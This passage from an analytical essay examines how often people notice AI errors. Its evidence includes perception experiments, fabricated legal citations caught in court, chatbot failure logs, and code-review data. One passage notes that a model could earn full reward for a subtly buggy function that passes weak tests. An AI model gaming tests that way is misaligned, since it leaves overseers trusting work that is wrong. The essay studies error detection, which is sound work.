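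The experts differed a good deal in their own ratings, so a wrong score is a less definite error than a case that does not exist. The researchers excluded candidate errors on which the experts had no clear consensus, and the detection results held under five ways of deciding the correct score. The experts also had good reason to give some credit to the scores the researchers had not altered, because seeing the system's judgment on these moved their own ratings closer to the agreed answer.

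People do better when the evidence is simple and fresh in mind. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, showed 27 participants, mostly students, a photograph for six seconds and then, word by word, a sentence that a small AI model had written about it. Half of the sentences contained a mistake, such as an object that wasn't there or the wrong number of people. The participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They caught 86% to 91% of the mistakes, depending on the type, which implies that they rejected about one in five of the accurate sentences. These figures give a d′ of about 2, with a slight bias towards rejecting sentences.

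Electrodes recorded the electrical activity of participants' brains. When participants went on to catch a mistake, the response was stronger than usual within about a fifth of a second of the wrong word. When they missed the mistake, this early response was absent. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that missed mistakes did not trigger the usual process of checking. If so, participants failed to notice these mistakes, rather than noticing and dismissing them. Readers of the Moses question appear to go wrong in the same way. But participants may have missed some mistakes because they had not taken in the relevant detail of the photograph during the six seconds, and the recordings cannot distinguish these misses from failures to check.

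Setting the estimates side by side shows how much depends on what people had besides the AI's output.

| Experiment | What people had besides the output | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | A photograph seen moments earlier | 2.0 |
| *EduPanel* | The video and their own earlier rating | 1.1 |
| Wen and colleagues, reading, before training | A long passage and three minutes | 0.5 |
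| Steyvers and colleagues | Whatever they already knew | 0.35 |
| Wen and colleagues, reading, after training | A long passage and three minutes | 0.1 |

Task difficulty and participant skill vary, so the exact order means little. The last row suggests that having a source does not guarantee a high d′ when people lack time to consult it and the errors are convincing.

Studies also differ in what they count as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of the criterion, so a reader comparing studies has to check which definition each uses. The paper compares people who saw the advice with a control group who did not, because someone who agrees with a right answer might have reached it without the advice.

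### What subject knowledge adds

*EduPanel* planted only errors that an expert could check against the video alone, so the 44% doesn't cover errors that require outside knowledge. One unplanted error suggests that those can be much harder to catch. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, a stage of the division. Cells copy their DNA before the division starts. The AI system flagged the mistake, but in the first round all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

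The experts' teaching skill didn't help them with a biology question, so a mistake that a biologist would probably have seen at once looked correct to them. A single case can't show how much subject knowledge helps, and none of these experiments compares specialists with others on the same errors. Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with varying ability among their study's limitations.

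People's accounts of how they spot errors also suggest that they notice the ones that knowledge or common sense can reveal. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said that they had encountered hallucinations, and more than half of those participants said that they recognized them mainly by their poor quality. Typical examples were answers that contradicted common sense or were inconsistent. An invented but well-formed citation has neither fault, so people who look for poor quality will seldom notice one. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

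### What running the code reveals

Programmers, unlike readers of prose, can run AI output to check it. This reveals some errors that the model gave no warning about. A missing bracket keeps a program from starting, and dividing by zero stops it partway through with an error message. Other errors let the program run but produce a wrong answer. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) notes that code with correct syntax can still have faulty logic, and that language models typically write code without feedback from running it.

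Suppose someone asks an assistant for a function that calculates how many pages a website needs to list *n* records, with ten records to a page. The assistant writes:

```
def page_count(n):
    return n // 10 + 1
```

The symbol `//` divides and drops the remainder, so 25 records give 2, and adding 1 makes 3 pages. The user tries three cases, and the result is right each time.

| Records | Correct number of pages | Function returns |
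|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 3 | 3 |
| 101 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 |

The last row is a case the user did not try. Twenty records fill exactly two pages, but the function returns three because it always adds a page for leftover records, even when there are none. The same error occurs whenever the number of records is a multiple of ten. Programmers call this a boundary error because it appears only at the edge between two cases. The function doesn't crash or print a message. The website shows an empty third page, which a visitor might notice but would probably attribute to something else. If another program used the number to order paper, perhaps nobody would notice.

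One input in ten exposes the error. Three inputs chosen at random would all pass 73% of the time, and a tester would need 22 random inputs for a 90% chance of finding the error. A tester who knows that mistakes cluster at boundaries would try the input 20 first and find it with one test. A model trained with Wen and colleagues' rule would receive the full reward for this function if the two simplest tests happened to use the inputs 7 and 25.

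Unlike a false citation, the function contains everything a reader needs to find the error. Working through the one line of code with *n* equal to 20 reveals it without running anything, so the older theory's advice to look harder applies. A reader could also find the errors in a program of several hundred lines with tangled branches, but this may take longer than writing the program from scratch. Evaluators in the programming task approved a smaller share of wrong outputs than those in the reading tasks, both before and after training. This may be partly because they could run the programs, although the groups also had different time limits and skills.

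Running a program helps only if the tester knows what the right result should be. Anyone can work out that 20 records need two pages, but when a program estimates a drug's effect from 50,000 patient records, nobody knows the answer in advance, and a wrong estimate looks as plausible as a right one. The tester then has to build a small dataset with a known effect and check whether the program recovers it.

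The expected results also have to come from a source that doesn't share the misunderstanding behind the code. If an assistant writes both the code and the tests on the mistaken assumption that a full page always needs another page after it, it will record 3 as the correct result for 20 records. The code and the tests will then agree despite the error, as the Royal Majesty's receiver and autopilot did.

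## Court filings and scholarly papers: who noticed the false citations

Several people have reason to check a court filing. The lawyer who signs it should have read the cases it cites, the opposing lawyers want to find fault with it, and the judge has to decide whether its argument is right. When a false citation gets past some of them, the court's written decision sometimes explains how. These decisions are evidence of how people handle false citations in their ordinary work, with their own money and reputations at stake and no experimenter prompting them to look for errors.

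### The database of AI hallucination cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected such decisions since April 2023. His public database held 1,870 on 11 August 2026, according to Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary site. By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The database grew by about five entries a day between those dates.

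Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found, or implied, that someone had relied on fabricated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Readers send him cases, and many entries include the sender's name. Some entries record warnings or orders to explain rather than fines, so the total is not a count of punishments.

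Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, and 466 of them list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". In many of these, the court must have inferred AI use largely from the errors themselves, which is reasonable for an invented case but less so for a misquotation.

People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries. Among lawyers, most work in small practices. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025) examined 114 US cases involving 129 firms and other offices. Half were solo practitioners, who have no colleague to catch an error before filing, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. But Pfefferkorn does not compare these shares with the share of all filings that small practices make, so her figures do not show that their lawyers are more careless. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) gives the same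 warning about its own British collection, in which 64% of entries involve people without lawyers.

### Three rounds of AI review

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer for one of the defendants in a New York trademark dispute, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against his client. It cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. By his own account, summarised in National Law Review (2026), he found cases through an internet search, put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself.

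Feldman told another lawyer that the tools he used for "cross-checking" had not flagged the errors, and that they did not verify citations to Westlaw, a legal database. He had therefore been reassured by tools that, by his own description, could not have caught the false citations. He said he had given up his subscription to a research service because of the cost, but later admitted that he could use research tools through a bar library, though this was less convenient than using the AI.

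Joel MacMull, who represented a different defendant, noticed the errors within two days. *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla's opinion of February 2026, describes MacMull's email to Feldman, which listed at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that lacked the quotations Feldman had attributed to them. MacMull also pointed out that the brief had an introduction followed by a largely duplicate "Preliminary Statement", which made him suspect that Feldman had used a language model.

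Even a light check would probably have found a false citation. Looking up five of the 60 citations at random would have had a 75% chance of turning up at least one of the 14 false ones, and looking up ten would have raised the chance to about 95%. If only two of the 60 had been false, the chance with ten lookups would have been 31%. Briefs with many fabrications are therefore more likely to be exposed, and so to end up in Charlotin's database, than briefs with one or two.

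Feldman's later filings contained more errors. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain himself, he replied in ornate prose about the scribes of ancient libraries. Three days later he filed a letter that opened with a nine-line run-on sentence. The contrast led Failla to examine both documents more closely, and she found that a quotation he attributed to the ruling on the Varghese citation was not in that ruling. A Google search showed that the words came from a law firm's article about it. She would have had less reason to look if he had used AI for both documents or written better himself.

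In August, Feldman submitted a proposed reply brief that cited a case called "Himmelstein v. Comcast" on a point of New York consumer law. MacMull reported that the case did not exist. The cited volume and page contained an opinion upholding a criminal conviction. Failla observed that even the nearest real case should have made a lawyer suspicious, because it came from a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and the question concerned New York law. A specialist could have doubted the citation without opening a database, but a member of the public would probably have noticed nothing odd.

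Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client. In October 2026 she also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the errors. She reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report false citations. Lawyers normally pay to check an opponent's citations, while much of the benefit goes to the court. Reimbursing them makes checking worthwhile in more cases, at least for lawyers who expect to find false citations and collect the money.

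### A correction that nobody read

In the Louisiana case *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft brief that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had written for the plaintiff's lawyer, Mr. Wilkins. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Wilkins asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

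The clerk's discovery gave Wilkins much better evidence of errors than most chatbot users get. He knew that the tool had invented quotations in this brief, so he had good reason to expect more. The order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), calls his decision to trust Claude to fix the brief "difficult to fathom". His behaviour resembles the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. He may, however, have assumed that the brief would be sound once the faults the clerk had found were fixed.

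The clerk checked the text before Claude changed it. A second check would probably have caught some of the seven errors, since the clerk had already shown they could catch this kind. But a corrected quotation looks the same whether the correction came from the original opinion or from the model, so nothing in the later draft showed that it needed another review.

Edwards caught the errors during his normal work. He was reviewing a motion to exclude evidence from a personal injury case, and he had to know what the earlier decisions said to rule on it. He fined Wilkins $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, and granted part of the motion.

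### A false citation for an undisputed point

The opposing lawyers also missed the errors in *Dec v. Mullin*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in March 2026. The petitioner's brief cited two non-existent cases and contained a false quotation. At oral argument the petitioner's lawyer denied using AI, and in a later letter admitted copying the cases from another brief, which could not be located. *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the judges criticised the petitioner's lawyer for failing to check the citations, and said that the opposing lawyers' failure to do so "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

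The false citations were in the section on the standard of review, which sets out how closely an appeals court examines the decision under appeal. Both sides agreed on that standard. An opposing lawyer who reads a correct and familiar statement of law has little reason to look up the cases cited for it, and gains little from showing that they don't exist. Opposing lawyers have the strongest incentive to check citations on which the outcome depends.

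Legal knowledge may even have made the false citations harder to detect. A reader who knows the legal standard can confirm that the sentence states it correctly, and may then assume the citation is real. The court declined to impose further sanctions partly because the fabrications supported an undisputed point, but a lawyer who copied the passage into another brief would still have spread two fabricated cases.

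Opponents sometimes catch such errors quickly. The same article mentions *In re Prince Global Holdings*, a New York bankruptcy case from April 2026, in which opponents noticed false citations in an emergency motion and told the lawyers who had filed it. Those lawyers then informed the court and credited their opponents.

### Invented cases and misused real ones

An invented case looks right on the page, but a quick search won't find it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, that finds the case a citation refers to. The tool doesn't help when a brief cites a real case for something the court never held. The search finds the case, which may make the reader more confident even though the error is still there.

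The table combines these differences with the company LawDistrict's breakdown of 3,609 documented errors, reported in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

| Error | Result of searching for the case | What exposes the error | Share of documented errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Nothing, or a different case | The search itself | 53% |
| False quotation from a real case | The case appears | Looking for the quoted words in the opinion | 20% |
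| Misstated real case | The case appears | Reading and understanding the opinion | 26% |

A reader with the opinion open needs little legal judgment to spot a false quotation, since they only have to check whether the words are there. A misstated holding is harder to spot. A holding is the point of law that a court decided, and lawyers can disagree about how far it reaches. Even with the source in hand, a reader's ability to tell misstated holdings from accurate ones (d′) may therefore be modest. Lawyers also overstated holdings before AI existed, so a misstated holding is weaker evidence than a false quotation that a machine wrote the brief.

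These shares cover only the errors that someone caught, and invented cases are the easiest to catch. As an illustration, if readers caught half of all invented cases but only a tenth of the false quotations and misstatements, invented cases would make up about 19% of all errors, not 53%. The true proportions are unknown, but the record almost certainly understates how common the subtler errors are.

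Some filings cite only real cases but misquote or misrepresent them. In *Barteca Holdings v. Tacobarn*, decided in Connecticut in August 2026, a lawyer had used three AI tools, and the filing contained four false quotations and four misrepresented holdings. A lawyer who looked up only the case names could have missed all of these errors. Bryan Sugar, the litigator who describes the case on Mondaq, considers such errors harder to catch than an obviously fictitious case.

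Hicks also cites tests in which briefs written by even the strongest AI models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Checking citations does not reveal a missing argument, so only someone who knows the case can notice it. The opposing lawyers might notice, but they benefit from the mistake and have no reason to mention it. The adversarial system therefore exposes false authorities better than it exposes needless concessions, which will rarely appear in a database of court decisions.

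### False references in scholarly work

As with legal citations, a search can show whether a scholarly work exists, but someone has to read it to check whether it supports the claim.

The best-known examples came to light after publication. *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, a law review article by Haber, mentions a paper that the journal PLOS ONE retracted after finding 18 references that nobody could verify and that ChatGPT had probably generated. Haber also cites a Retraction Watch investigation that found a dozen fabricated or erroneous citations in a Springer Nature textbook on machine learning. In May 2025 a White House health commission published a report that cited fabricated sources. Officials at first dismissed these as "formatting issues".

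The PLOS ONE paper had authors and editors who could have looked up its references, but they missed 18 false ones, probably because nobody had both the job of checking them and something to gain from it. A peer reviewer can judge a paper's method without opening most of the works it cites. Many references also support background statements that the reviewer already accepts, as the false cases in *Dec v. Mullin* did. Scholarly publishing has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer, although a rival researcher or a reader who follows up a reference may play a similar part.

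These examples show that false references can pass review, but not how often. Estimating the rate requires checking every reference in a random sample of published papers. Such an audit needs a rule for separating invented works from real ones cited with a wrong year or a misspelled author, because people made those mistakes long before chatbots. It would not count false references that reviewers caught before publication, so measuring how well reviewers detect them also requires the submitted manuscripts.

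### How an uncaught error spreads

Haber argues that the larger danger is the spread of false citations that nobody catches. In what he calls the Invisible Ripple Effect, an AI-generated error enters a professional document, other people reuse it, and each reuse gives it more authority. A lawyer might take a fabricated precedent from one of the firm's old briefs, and a later court opinion might then repeat it, leading readers to accept it on the judge's authority.

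Haber distinguishes this from an information cascade, in which people set aside their own judgment because they see what others have chosen. In his account, professionals defer to the AI's text because it looks authoritative, before anyone else has endorsed it. He also distinguishes it from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which tightly connected systems break down suddenly, because he describes slow contamination through unnoticed reuse. He thinks AI errors are harder to trace than ordinary professional mistakes, partly because a model can give the same error to many users.

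A lawyer who sees the same unfamiliar case in three different briefs will reasonably take this as evidence that the case is real. But if all three lawyers who cited it copied from one brief or asked the same model, the three citations are no better evidence than one. The Royal Majesty's chart and map matched for the same reason, because they shared a source.

There is good evidence that false citations can pass from one brief to another. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a lawyer copied two false cases from an earlier brief into a new one, and the opposing lawyers accepted them. The earlier brief could not be found, so it could not be corrected. False citations may also reach judges' decisions. Charlotin's database lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI in *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California appeal decided in May 2026, and records that the appeal court reversed the judgment. The entry does not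 give the reason for the reversal, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Haber has less evidence for the later stages, in which a falsehood becomes professional consensus. He describes them as a predictable sequence, but in his introduction he mostly writes about what fabrications "may" or "could" do. Reuse also gives more people the chance to check. If there is a 20% chance that someone looks up a false case each time a new brief repeats it, the chance that it passes through ten briefs unnoticed is about 11%. But discovering it in one brief does nothing about the other nine unless somebody tells their readers. The chance of a check could also be much lower than 20% if the false case supports an undisputed point.

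Haber also argues that hallucinations become more frequent as models improve, citing a newspaper report from May 2025. One newspaper report is weak evidence for a general trend, and his argument does not depend on that trend. If errors became rarer, people would have less reason to check, and the remaining errors could still spread.

Because he is concerned about errors spreading, he wants institutions to contain them as well as prevent them, correct decisions that relied on them and become more resilient to later ones. When someone finds a false citation, this would mean tracing the other documents that repeat it. The Tulsa court in the divorce case *Haddock*, another entry in Charlotin's list from May 2026, took a step in this direction when it ordered an audit of a law firm's knowledge base.

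### Why the record gives no detection rate

A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, a court discusses it, and Charlotin finds the decision or is told about it. Vaquill counted 361 US entries involving lawyers for 2026 up to October. That count is consistent with about 400 affected filings if 90% were caught and recorded, or about 36,000 if only 1% were.

The growth in entries is just as hard to interpret. The database has 14 US lawyer entries for 2024 and 207 for 2025. More lawyers may have filed false citations, but judges and opponents also learned to look for them, and more people contributed to the database as it became better known.

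*Dec v. Mullin* illustrates how false citations that nobody notices go unrecorded. Readers know that the opposing lawyers overlooked two false cases only because someone caught them later. If the judges had also accepted the citations, the case would look like an ordinary appeal.

Court filings are often public, so researchers could partly estimate how often false citations go unnoticed. They would draw briefs at random, look up every citation and read the court record to see whether anyone had objected. The Free Law Project offers software that compares a brief's citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. A person would still have to check the flagged citations.

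The result would be a detection rate for invented cases, mainly in federal courts because their filings are collected in one place, though most US cases are in state courts. To estimate the rate for misstated holdings, lawyers would have to read the cited opinions. Two lawyers should read each opinion independently, since they will sometimes disagree about whether a brief misstates the law.

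## Usage logs and production systems: failures that left no trace

Court decisions include only the false citations that someone exposed. Chat transcripts, the output of automated jobs and software change histories also include errors that nobody reported. If researchers can judge which outputs were wrong, they can estimate how often AI fails in ordinary use. It is harder to tell whether users noticed the errors, because a log usually contains evidence of this only when someone reacted.

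### A hundred thousand conversations

WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to annotate 100,000 of these conversations. The model tagged 63% as containing a failure, and classed 79% of the failures as invisible, 12% as visible and 9% as mixed.

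In this scheme, a failure is visible if the user reacts to it, for instance by correcting the chatbot, complaining or repeating the request. It is invisible if the user "did not catch it or react to it", and mixed if the user reacted to one problem but not to another. Invisible failures therefore include both cases where the user believed the answer and cases where the user saw that it was useless and closed the window.

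Three patterns were most common. In the "walkaway", the conversation ends with the user's goal unmet and no complaint. In the "silent mismatch", the chatbot answers a somewhat different request from the one the user made. In the "confidence trap", it states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user does not challenge it.

Only the confidence trap closely matches a camouflaged error. Someone who asks for a 50-word summary and gets 100 words can see the mismatch, and may shorten the text without telling the chatbot. It is even harder to tell from a walkaway whether the person noticed the error, since an unsatisfied person has good reason to leave.

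Much of the 79% comes from the way people use chatbots. In the sample for an earlier version of the paper, 63.5% of conversations had only one user message. A user who never writes again can't correct the answer, so nearly every failure in these conversations counts as invisible. Among conversations with several turns, Potts and Sudhof found that only 50% of failures were invisible. If every failure in a single-message conversation is invisible, and half of the others are, single-message conversations must account for about 58% of all failures to produce the 79% total.

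The lower figure does not measure the rate of unnoticed failures either. Users who spot a mistake and want it fixed write back, which turns a single-turn conversation into a longer one, so longer conversations overrepresent users who noticed a mistake.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to expert users and results that are easy to check. Programmers also have a practical reason to report faults, because pasting an error message back into the chat is often the quickest way to get working code, whereas a novelist who dislikes a paragraph can rewrite it without telling the model.

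### How the annotator decided

The annotation had two stages. In the first, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 tagged each conversation with signals from a list of more than 60, such as "user corrects AI" or "factual error". The second stage used those signals to determine whether the conversation had failed, whether the failure was visible, and which patterns it fitted.

Potts and Sudhof gave the second stage three kinds of input and, for each, measured how well separate annotations of the same conversations agreed. They used kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

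| Input to the second stage | All failure labels | "Invisible" | "No failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals only | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Transcript only | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Signals and transcript | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Annotators who saw just the transcript agreed only moderately on whether a conversation had failed invisibly or not failed at all. They agreed much more when given the signals, and the difference was largest for the walkaway, where kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.81. However, annotators who start from the same signals will also repeat any mistakes in them.

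Agreement on the individual signals was also uneven. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the chatbot, but 0.49 for whether the chatbot had made a factual error. A user's correction appears in the transcript, whereas recognising a factual error takes outside knowledge. An annotator that relies on the conversation and its own training can miss a convincing fabrication, just as a user can, or flag a correct answer as wrong. The 63% therefore depends on the model annotator's d′ and criterion, as it would with any other observer.

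The earlier version of the paper shows how much the overall failure rate depends on the method. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tagged 168,563 WildChat conversations and was told to leave ambiguous signals untagged. A conversation counted as a failure only if the model tagged the user's goal as unmet. By this measure, 18% of conversations failed, and 78% of those failures were invisible, almost the same share as in the revision. The similar shares are limited evidence that the figure is accurate, because both versions drew on the same mostly single-message conversations.

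For that version, Potts and Sudhof each read 100 transcripts next to the model's analysis of them. They judged the annotations good and wrote that the model caught issues they tended to overlook. This procedure works well for finding tags that are plainly wrong, but poorly for finding errors that both the model and the reader missed. A reader who has seen the model's reasoning may also be inclined to accept it. In *EduPanel*, by contrast, the experts scored each video before they saw the system's opinion.

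Potts and Sudhof both work at Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford. TWiT's *Can Your AI Be Failing Silently* describes Bigspin as Potts's company and says it analyses real conversations between people and AI systems to find this kind of failure. Bigspin therefore benefits from a finding that ordinary monitoring misses most failures. They have published their data and code, so others can rerun the annotation with a different model or a narrower definition of failure.

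### The same prompts, newer models

The WildChat answers came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof therefore sent the prompts from 2,000 single-turn exchanges to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and annotated the new answers in the same way. They call this set Future-2K. The failure rate was 41.7% for the original answers and under 10% for the newer models. The "vast majority" of the remaining failures were still invisible.

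The fall in the failure rate on Future-2K can show that newer models fail less often on these prompts, but not whether people notice the remaining failures. No WildChat user ever read the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them, and any failures were almost bound to be invisible.

For the earlier version, a Claude Opus model examined 1,044 failed conversations and attributed 91% of the failures at least partly to how the user and the chatbot interacted, such as the chatbot answering a vague request without asking what it meant. That version estimated that 94% of these failures would persist with a more capable model, but in Future-2K the failure rate dropped by more than three-quarters. Although the samples and definitions differed, Future-2K deserves more weight because it was a direct test rather than a model's prediction.

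Some failures persisted. Claude Sonnet answered without clarifying the request in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% for the original responses, but gave more than the user had asked for in 27.9%, up from 17.2%. The rate of outright malfunctions rose from 1.5% to 3.5%. The prompts were the same ones people had typed in 2023 and 2024, so the rise can't be due to users now expecting more of AI, as Potts and Sudhof suggest they may.

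At low failure rates, the annotator's mistakes matter more. Suppose that 5% of answers fail, and that the annotator catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It would report a failure rate of about 9%, and just over half of the reported failures would be false alarms. With the newest models, the annotator is also judging answers from models about as capable as itself. If Claude Opus 4.6 has learned something false, it may both include the error in an answer and mark that answer correct.

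Even a 1% failure rate would have affected 26 million ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, based on the count of 2.6 billion a day that Potts and Sudhof cite.

### Four thousand tests and one reader

A developer who runs an AI system and also receives its output can find out in much more detail what went wrong. Wu, whose assistant sent out the false report of a crisis at Hugging Face, documented 22 silent failures in that system between 9 April and 2 June 2026. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs, which collect material, summarise it with language models and send the results by chat message. It had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. The tests and checks kept passing during most of the incidents, which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

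Wu traced the Hugging Face report to one malformed character in text the system had collected from the web. The character made the program stop partway through writing a request to a language model. The model's server received the incomplete request and replied with error 400, the standard code for a request the server can't read. A logging function then printed the error on the channel that programs use for results instead of the one for diagnostics. The next program treated everything on the results channel as findings from the user's notes, so it saved the error. A second language model, instructed to look for themes across the findings, received many error messages and wrote an analysis of platform trouble.

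Most of this is ordinary software failure. In a conventional pipeline, error text in place of data would probably have produced a garbled digest, and the reader would have seen the problem at once. The language model turned the error text into prose, which removed the evidence of the earlier failures. Redirecting the log to the diagnostics channel stopped this sequence of failures.

In a second case, the system stored one of its own alerts in the chat history as if it were part of the conversation. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to change a security setting on the computer.

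Wu reports that roughly 70% of the 22 failures, or about 15, were discovered by a person reading the output as a user would. Automated tests discovered practically none, but that follows from how Wu chose the cases, since a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. The 70% figure doesn't show that people are good at spotting convincing fabrications, because only four of the 22 incidents involved invented content. The others included jobs that never ran and error messages stripped of their cause. The reader typically remarked that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. These failures were silent, but anyone expecting a message could notice that it was missing. Wu later automated some of this reading with a language model that reviews each day's output.

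Checks can fail silently as well. For months, 67 of Wu's checks ran an empty command, which always succeeds, because the program that ran them looked for their code under the wrong name. Wu found this out only after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught, which set off no alarm. In the longest incident, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. The diagnostic tools lacked permission to inspect the disk and returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. As with Schwartz's failed search for Varghese, an empty result could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the tool had no access to it.

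All of this comes from one system, and its owner also wrote the paper. Claude helped to build the system and to write both the incident reports and the paper. No independent reviewer classified the incidents. Wu says the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator, and most people don't spend half an hour a week critically reading their software's output, as Wu did. The count leaves out failures that were still undetected in June, which might be the hardest to spot.

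### Twice as many changes, the same share undone

Software companies keep a different kind of log. A programmer proposes a change to the code as a pull request, a colleague reviews it, and someone merges it into the product. If the change causes trouble, someone can revert it, or undo it with another change. Managers often use the share of changes that are reverts as a rough measure of quality.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

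| Measure | Before the rise in AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts fell slightly.

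One reading is that quality did not decline, either because the AI tools wrote code about as sound as the developers' own or because the automated reviewers caught what human reviewers had caught before. If looser review had let through many more broken changes, someone would have had to undo them.

The other reading is that people noticed fewer of the faults. The revert rate is roughly the share of changes that are faulty, multiplied by the share of faults that people notice, multiplied by the share of noticed faults that they handle by reverting. In a hypothetical example, if 4% of changes are faulty, people notice half of the faults, and they revert half of those, the revert rate is 1%. If the faulty share doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter of the faults, the rate is still 1%.

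Some evidence supports the first reading. A change that crashes the product gets noticed whether or not anyone reviewed it, so the flat rate is fairly good evidence against a surge in obvious breakage. After adjusting for size, AI-labelled pull requests got about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. Reviewers were apparently not approving them without scrutiny. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work, although He and colleagues call this test coarse because they could not see which files each change touched.

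Other figures are harder to reconcile with it. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. If AI makes repairs easy to write, developers may patch faulty changes they would once have reverted, and the revert rate would stay low even as faults increased.

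Fast growth in output also pushes the rate down when faults take weeks to surface, because each month's reverts relate to the smaller output of earlier months. After the target was set, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This means that developers seldom used the label on changes that undid other changes, and does not measure how often anyone undid AI-written code. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems that take longer to appear.

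A boundary error like the one in the page-count function, which adds an empty last page whenever the number of records is a multiple of ten, could stay in a product for years. The tests would not catch it, it would not cause a crash, and a visitor who saw the blank page would probably not report it.

Human review has thinned at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Pull requests with traces of AI authorship were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a formal human review, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines also fell, which the paper treats as a sign of reduced attention. It could equally mean that the code needed fewer comments, or that AI tools write more lines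 to do the same job. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that a person wrote with an AI tool closed without an explicit review. Among these pull requests, those from people who did not own the code got approval faster than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work.

To choose between the two readings, the company could have experienced engineers closely examine a random sample of merged changes from before and after the target, without knowing the date or author of each change. If the later changes contained more faults, the flat revert rate would mean that people were noticing or undoing a smaller share of them. Reading the code would not reveal every fault, so the engineers would also have to run it and compare its output with results worked out separately.

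### From reactions to noticing

Chat logs provide a lower bound on how often users notice failures. In the WildChat sample, 21% of failures were visible or mixed, so if the annotations are right, users noticed something wrong in at least about a fifth of failed conversations. The true share could be as high as 100%, since users who say nothing may still have noticed the failure. Among failed conversations with several turns, the lower bound is about 50%.

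A company with access to more than the transcript could narrow the range of estimates for undetected errors. A chatbot that links to its sources can record whether the user opened them, and a coding tool can record whether the programmer ran the code or rewrote it. But a user who opens a source may still misread it, and a programmer who rewrites a function may have found a fault or just preferred another style.

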